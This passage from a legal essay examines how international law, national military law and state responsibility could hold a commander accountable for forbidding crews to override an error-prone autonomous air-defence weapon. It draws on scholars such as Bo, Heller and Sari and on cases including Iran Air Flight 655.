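All three international routes are difficult because the colonel risked civilian lives but did not want anyone to attack civilians. National laws differ on how far taking such a risk makes a person guilty of a serious crime, and the ICTY appeal judges compared several of these laws in Blaškić.

- The Model Penal Code, an influential American model law, defines recklessness as consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. The colonel could answer that his rule saved more lives than it cost. That answer would fail if he could have let crews check a track's speed without endangering the base.
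- Australia's High Court held that someone who does not intend to kill or seriously injure is guilty of murder only if he knew that his act would probably do so. The colonel did not know this about any single engagement.
- German courts ask whether the accused saw the result as possible and not completely remote, and came to terms with it for the sake of his goal. The colonel may meet this test, since he read the figure and issued the rule anyway.

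The International Criminal Court's judges have held that recklessness does not meet the Rome Statute's general standard of intent, as Buchan and Tsagourias point out. Article 28 makes commanders liable for negligence, but only if a subordinate has committed a crime. A reckless commander whose crews are all honestly mistaken is therefore liable under neither provision.

Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, argues that lawyers should not accept this gap as a fact of war. She regards military AI as part of a system of people and machines whose errors compound one another. An operator may make a "forced error", which earlier failures in the system made inevitable. Bo expects the law to increasingly penalise people for failing to supervise or intervene, because supervision is becoming the main human role. She also thinks it is likely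 to move from requiring direct intent towards liability for risks the accused knew of or could have foreseen.

The colonel would be in serious trouble under a standard based on risk, because he knew from the test report what could happen. But judges at the International Criminal Court could not easily adopt that standard on their own. Article 22 of the Statute requires them to interpret crimes strictly, not to extend them by analogy, and to resolve any ambiguity in favour of the accused. The Court's member states would probably have to amend the Statute or pass domestic laws.

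Bo was replying to Kevin Jon Heller, who is much less worried about the gap. She says he argues that the law already leaves some deaths unpunished, such as when a soldier genuinely mistakes a civilian vehicle for a tank or a reliable missile malfunctions. Autonomous weapons would concern him only if they widened this gap, and he expects them to misidentify fewer targets than people do. Bo answers that nobody has good enough statistics on human targeting errors to make the comparison. She also doubts that all these deaths are innocent mistakes, because calling them mistakes can conceal failures in how a force selects its targets.

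Heller's argument protects the operator better than it protects the colonel. The soldier in his missile example is innocent because he did not suspect a malfunction, but the colonel had a report describing one. Still, convicting commanders merely for knowing an error rate would be too harsh, since every weapon fails sometimes. Bo asks whether an error rate of 50% or 70% would make a weapon unlawful in itself, and finds wide disagreement about how much error to tolerate.

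The colonel forbade his crews to act on evidence that the weapon had failed, which is worse than using an imperfect weapon. A workable crime of recklessness would have to focus on whether a commander refused, without good reason, to take precautions that would have reduced a known risk. That would cover the colonel if his crews had time to check and better instructions would have saved lives overall. It would not cover a commander who forbade overrides because honest testing showed that they caused more deaths than they prevented.

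Spadaro would rather leave the law as it is and make sure that a human has enough control over each weapon to be directly responsible for it. The responsibility of superiors would then follow from that person's. This works poorly when doctrine mandates deference, because an operator may have all the necessary controls but be forbidden to use them.

### Dereliction and negligence under national military law

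National military law fits the colonel's conduct best. In the United States, prosecutors could charge him with dereliction of duty without proving a war crime, a crime by the operator or intent to harm civilians. They would have to show that he had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and neglected it. If the neglect led to a death, he could face up to 18 months' confinement. Prosecutors might also be able to charge him with negligent homicide or involuntary manslaughter, but they would then have to prove that his rule caused the deaths.

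This is also the only one of the four routes that fits the 2003 Patriot shootdowns, because killing friendly aircrew by mistake is not a war crime.

It may be hard to say which duty the colonel breached. The duty of appropriate care in Directive 3000.09 extends to people who authorise or direct the use of autonomous weapons, but the directive sets no maximum error rate. The colonel could also say that a general had approved the rule. The charge would be much stronger if he had ignored a specific instruction, such as one requiring crews to confirm a track's speed when civilian flights are nearby.

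National prosecution also depends on whether the armed forces are willing to prosecute their own officers. The generals who decide whether to charge the colonel may have approved similar rules, and they may prefer to reprimand him or remove him from command. James Kraska, a legal scholar whom Spadaro cites, includes such measures in a broader idea of "command accountability". These measures suit a commander who was careless in a way no criminal law clearly covers, but they may leave the victims' families without a public account of what he knew.

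### Feasible precautions and state responsibility

Even if nobody is guilty of a crime, the colonel's rule may breach the duty to verify targets in Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol, which binds those who plan or decide on an attack. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari 2026) defines verification as gathering information, assessing its reliability, determining the target's legal status, and identifying the particular object to attack. Sari concludes that nobody can complete this when switching on an autonomous weapon, because the weapon has not yet found the object. The International Committee of the Red Cross, by contrast, suggests that a human must complete it before launch. On either view, the colonel could not verify the airliner weeks in advance by issuing a rule. If the operator had time to check the airliner's speed, forbidding her to act on the result would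 be hard to defend, but a ten-second check is not feasible when she has only five seconds. Spadaro notes that breaching this duty is not in itself an international crime, though it can make the state responsible.

A state can be responsible for a violation even if no individual is found guilty. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, argues that military AI raises no unique problems for state responsibility, because a commander still has to authorise the weapon's use. She identifies a problem that predates AI, which is whether an honest and reasonable mistake violates the ban on attacking civilians. Some scholars say it does, but the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission held in 2005 that the ban includes a subjective element. The colonel's government could cite that ruling, but would find it harder to call the mistake reasonable if he had forbidden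 his crews to correct it. Governments often compensate victims without admitting a breach. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of those killed on Iran Air Flight 655 but did not accept legal liability.

### The absence of prosecutions

No court is known to have tried a commander for ordering crews to defer to an automated weapon. Bo wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet prosecuted a war crime involving autonomous weapons or AI-enabled targeting. Prosecutions for unlawful attacks are rare in general. The United States has also not joined the International Criminal Court, so the court could try an American commander only in certain circumstances, for instance if the crime took place on a member state's territory.

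Bo looks to accidents involving aircraft and self-driving vehicles to suggest what courts might do. In some of these cases, control had shifted to automated systems, but the pilot or the person in the car was still blamed. The Army board's recommendation to reprimand the tactical director after the F/A-18 shootdown fits this pattern.
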